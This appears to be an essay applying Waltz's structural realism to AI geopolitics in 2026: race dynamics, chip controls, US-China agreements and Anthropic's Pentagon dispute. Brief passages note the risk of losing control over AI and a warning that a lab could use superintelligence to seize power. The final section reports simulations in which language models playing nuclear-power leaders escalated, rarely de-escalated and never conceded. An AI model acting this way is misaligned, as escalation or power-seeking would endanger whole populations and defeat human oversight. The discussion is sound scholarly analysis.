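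James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection that AGI will not end the great powers' vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. An attacker would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its rival or a perfect defence against the missiles that survived. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker also cannot test its plan under real conditions. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival that had prepared its forces well.

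Fearon's point about testing should hold despite most advances in AI, because even a cleverer plan would still be untested. This strengthens Waltz's argument that a second-strike force provides security, though a state can still suffer badly without being invaded or defeated in a nuclear war. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and subvert societies from within. A theory of great powers explains little about these threats.

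Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack first if it feared that its rival was about to disarm it. Miles Brundage shares this concern and warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument depends on rivals sharing information about their progress, which they are unlikely to do if they are frightened.

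In a review of a volume on AI and geopolitics edited by the historian Hal Brands, Alnajar describes a chapter by Jacquelyn Schneider that draws on experiments and wargames. Schneider finds fear "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". Wargame players face no real attack, so their choices are limited evidence of how leaders would act. Still, the finding casts some doubt on Mueller's warning, and on any neorealist's expectation that insecurity will drive states into preventive attacks.

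### The case for restraint

A year into Donald Trump's second term, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *AI and Grand Strategy*, which draws on defensive realism. In it, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that nuclear deterrence and a favourable position in the world keep the United States secure, and that China's pursuit of AI dominance is "not an existential threat". On this view, a gap in AI matters only if it grows large enough to undermine American security.

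Lonergan and Jensen want fewer military commitments abroad and more investment in chips, data, energy and supply chains at home. They also favour less punitive trade policies, partly because the United States depends on other countries. By their figures, China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths.

Despite their restraint elsewhere, they want the United States to try to lead in AI, with lighter regulation so that its companies can grow. A Chinese official who cannot be sure of American intentions might find this policy hard to tell apart from racing. The policy is close to what Waltz called internal balancing, and he would have expected China to respond in kind.

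The strongest answer to Lonergan and Jensen is that nuclear weapons deter only some threats. A rival far ahead in AI might cripple power grids or coerce American allies without doing anything that would justify a nuclear reply. If the rival's lead also kept growing, the United States could not wait for proof of danger and then catch up. Alnajar quotes Brands's conclusion that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage".

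Brands's answer works only if the United States can keep its advantage. Mark Leonard argues in the same volume that AI will become a commodity, which would erase any gain from being first. Alnajar also notes that Brands expects first movers to be overtaken eventually, but that he applies this only to America's rivals. The case for restraint is therefore strongest if leads in AI are short-lived and nuclear deterrence holds. If either condition fails, restraint becomes much riskier.

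### The objection from shared danger

In the arguments described so far, the danger comes from a rival's success. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, argued that some threats endanger everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he examined human-made threats that could cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction. He proposed a security policy aimed at the survival of humankind, and warned that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

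Sears directly challenged Waltz in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, arguing that existential threats make states depend on one another to survive, so no state can secure itself by self-help alone.

AI powers could share dangers other than an AI that escapes human control. The NonZero Newsletter describes two scenarios. In one, self-replicating AI hackers fall into the hands of a non-state group and damage infrastructure across borders. In the other, an AI power mistakes a computer failure for an attack and strikes back.

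In his doctoral thesis, summarized in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to humanity. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that states fail when they fear a rival more than the common threat, and that which fear is greater depends on the stability of the distribution of power, domestic interests, and leaders' beliefs.

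Waltz had anticipated much of this. In 1979 he accepted that the world's problems called for global solutions, but pointed out that no global agency existed to provide them. "Necessities do not create possibilities," he wrote. His example was the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Winston Churchill had seen that the race was likely to end in disaster and that Britain had no realistic choice but to take part. Waltz concluded that states could escape such a situation only if the structure of the international system changed.

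Elsewhere in the book, Waltz was less pessimistic. He thought that very large states have a bigger stake in the system and are more likely to look after it, and that two great powers would manage common problems better than several. Sears and Waltz therefore agree that the outcome depends on the great powers, but they disagree about whether leaders who understood the danger could act on it while anarchy lasts.

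### A game of two states

A simple game helps show when they could. Two states each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs for one of the states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 1 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better to race whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, when they would each have got 3 by holding back. Churchill's naval race had this form.

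Now suppose that winning alone is dangerous too, perhaps because the winner may lose control of what it has built, so the value of winning alone falls from 4 to 2. A state should now hold back if its rival does, since 3 is more than 2, but it should still race if its rival races.

The choice then depends on how much the state trusts its rival to hold back. Let p be the probability that the rival does so. Holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, so the state should hold back only if p is above one half. In the original game, racing was the better choice for any value of p.

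How much trust a state needs also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the payoff for being left behind falls from 1 to 0, because the rival's lead would be decisive, p has to be above two thirds. If it rises to 1.5, because nuclear weapons keep even a state that falls behind fairly safe, p only has to be above one third. So if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, restraint is easier than it looks, but the belief that the first to arrive wins everything makes it harder. The physicist Max Tegmark describes an extreme case, a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone finishes. Being left behind is then no worse than winning, and a state should hold back if there is any chance that its rival will.

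The Biological Weapons Convention shows how this can work. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because its nuclear arsenal could deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Fear of cheating was justified, but the United States survived the cheating because it had not relied on the treaty for its safety.

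With AI, each government would have to believe that winning is dangerous and know that the other believed it too. A government that still saw a prize worth 4 would race, and its rival would have to follow. A pause could also benefit one side more, by preserving the leader's advantage or giving the follower time to catch up.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognizable. This would reduce the need for trust without requiring a world authority, though members would still have to believe that nobody was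 hiding military work inside civilian systems. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. He described their rivalry as one of two barely controlled races, along with the one between a handful of companies.

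## The events of 2026 set against the theory

Most of what happened in AI during 2026 can be explained without Waltz's theory. Companies wanted profits, and politicians wanted to look tough or secure a deal. Events support the theory only where those motives alone would have produced a different outcome.

### Whether AI changes a state's rank

Waltz's theory implies that AI affects a state's rank only by changing the state's combined strength. It also implies that two states well ahead of the rest will treat each other as the main danger and rely mostly on their own efforts.

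Adam Segal, who runs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the AI world "currently bipolar" in *The AI Balance of Power*. By his figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in the clusters of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three.

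The two leaders in AI were already the two strongest states by most of Waltz's measures. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states all hope for an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips or energy, but Segal is unsure whether this is realistic. By December 2026 AI had not made any of them a great power. So far, great-power status seems to have produced strength in AI more than the reverse, because building the best models takes enormous amounts of capital and electricity. Much of the American lead came from companies seeking profit. This does not contradict Waltz's theory, which starts from the distribution of capabilities and is not meant to explain how states got them.

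AI could still change the gap between the two leaders. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. To gain it, a state would have to find valuable tasks for the system, do them more cheaply than by other means, and turn the results into wealth, power and influence.

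Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, control over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political effects. The last two could weaken the state that reached AGI first. Waltz counted political stability and competence among the components of a state's power, so AGI could strengthen a state in one respect and weaken it in another. Stokes assumes that AGI arrives and reasons about the consequences, leaving open how large each effect would be.

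Experts disagree about how many actors will be able to build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, asked more than 350 people to describe the world of 2035 on scales from zero to one hundred. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build such models, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle.

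If the majority is right, AI may come to resemble electricity, which does little to set one great power above another because they all need it. If the minority is right, and the few are states, AI would entrench today's leaders. Neither result would make Waltz's theory obsolete by his own standard. In 2000 he held that only a change of the international system itself would do that, and he classed big changes in transport, communication and warfare as changes within the system.

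### Copying the leader and fearing to depend on it

Waltz expected competition to make followers copy leaders. A September briefing from CNAS (2026) describes Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run, as increasingly capable.

That progress fits ordinary commercial competition about as well as it fits Waltz's account of emulation. A Chinese company trying to win users from better-known competitors has an obvious reason to publish its models. Fear of a rival state does not explain that choice, since American companies and the Pentagon can download the models too.

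China has not clearly copied the American goal either. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which is closer to what Waltz would expect.

Chips offer a better test because security and profit conflict. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used for advanced AI, although Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, would earn more if it could sell them freely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a steady expansion "in fits and starts" under Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The continuity between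 two such different presidents counts in favour of Waltz's theory.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in a datacentre in another country, such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Datacentres that already provide more than this amount have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant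 to stop companies from using third countries to get round the existing controls.

Domestic politics probably explains much of the timing. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to control remote access. In 2025, by contrast, the Trump administration announced after protests from industry and allies that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme that Biden's officials had issued that January. Rivalry with China helps explain why the United States restricts chips, but not why it loosened the rules in 2025 and tightened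 them in 2026.

China's response may be the year's best evidence for Waltz. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few while trying to build up their own industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If he was right on both points, China was accepting worse chips to avoid depending on a rival. Companies that cared only about profit would have bought the H200s, which makes this the kind of hard case Waltz asked for. In July, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

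Bessent had a motive for playing down Chinese chips, though, and Chinese companies may not have ordered the H200 because they could rent better chips in Malaysia or buy them from smugglers. The November rule may help show which explanation is right. If orders stay low once renting becomes difficult, fear of dependence is the better explanation, whereas a jump in orders would mean that Chinese companies had mostly been getting their computing power elsewhere.

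### Agreements between rivals

In Waltz's theory, anarchy limits cooperation but does not rule it out, so the United States and China should be able to agree on measures that require little sacrifice from either and leave each able to look after itself.

The United States and China did reach agreements on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to arrange further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

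In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

None of this required either country to give up a weapon, a chip or a model. Either could break the Shenzhen promise without the other finding out, but neither would lose much by keeping it, since few leaders would want a machine to start a war without them. The competition went on, and the new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that this would not affect the military agreement.

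Ideology explains the limits of these agreements about as well as anarchy does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". An administration with other beliefs might have accepted more. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's dislike of regulation could explain this difference, but so could a concern for relative gains, because rules that slow everyone down tend to set the leader back more than the follower.

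An agreement would count against Waltz's theory if a government believed that the lead in AI might decide its security and still gave up ground it could not quickly recover, relying on its rival's word or on an outside body for protection. An agreement that only favoured one side would not be enough. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and Waltz could easily explain this because both countries could still retaliate.

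One such agreement would be an American promise to stop training stronger models while China caught up, with no way to check what China was doing. Another would be an international agency with the power to shut down datacentres in both countries, if both obeyed it even against their own interests. Waltz's theory could accommodate a treaty with equal limits, mutual inspections and a right to withdraw, though it would be a remarkable achievement, because each state would still depend on what it could see and do for itself. Few experts expect even that much order. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, more than 80 percent of respondents gave the coherence of AI governance in 2035 a score below 50.

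### Companies and the state

Segal argues that technology companies are becoming comparable in power to countries in some respects. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The leading labs understand their models better than regulators do. Segal also thinks companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

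Waltz's test is whether nonstate actors can rival the great powers, and bullying a weak state would not meet it. He expected states to remake the rules for them "when the crunch comes".

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a lab confronting a great power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

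The courts disagreed about whether the government's designations of Anthropic were lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, which rested on a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

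The Pentagon may have feared depending on a supplier that set conditions, which would fit Waltz's argument about dependence even though the supplier was American. Even the California ruling does little to show that companies now rival states, because Anthropic won by asking one part of the American state to restrain another and could not have made the Pentagon obey on its own.

Anthropic did have some bargaining power. According to Segal, the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon penalized the company, so the government either could not stop using Claude immediately or did not want to. But the government could replace Anthropic because Google and OpenAI make competing models, so the company was not the government's equal.

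The case is weaker evidence of why the state acted. Segal describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies, and the California court's finding of retaliation supports him. If he is right, the motive was domestic. The chip controls are a clearer example of a state rewriting the rules because of a foreign rival, and they bind one of the richest companies in the world. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies.

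This could change if a lab built superintelligence before any government did. Segal warns that such a lab could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons to seize power. A lab that could do that and hold off the American state would pass Waltz's test.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London argues that games between AI models directly challenge structural realism. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to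 all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

Nine of the games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority, by 57 percent to 43, but it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In the games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne takes structural realism to assume that the more powerful state should prevail, and concludes that power brings no strategic benefit unless opponents believe the state will use it.

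Waltz did not make that assumption. His theory concerns the pressures on all states and the patterns that emerge over many contests, while the winner of any one crisis also depends on resolve, skill and luck. The United States, for example, lost in Vietnam but remained one of the two great powers. Waltz also measured power by a state's combined capabilities, whereas the 57–43 split covers only nuclear forces, and Payne had given one country better technology and the other stronger conventional forces. Waltz thought a larger nuclear arsenal gave almost no advantage between two states that can both retaliate, so he would largely have expected GPT-5.2's defeats.

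The results also rest on very few games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. In two of GPT-5.2's games, an accident turned a limited nuclear strike or a final warning into all-out war.

Payne's findings on deterrence fit Waltz's theory less well. Waltz believed that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would make leaders cautious, but opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes, and no model chose to make a concession. Human leaders have behaved more as Waltz expected, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Newer models may behave differently from the three Payne tested, but his results give the United States and China a practical reason to keep the promise they made in Shenzhen.
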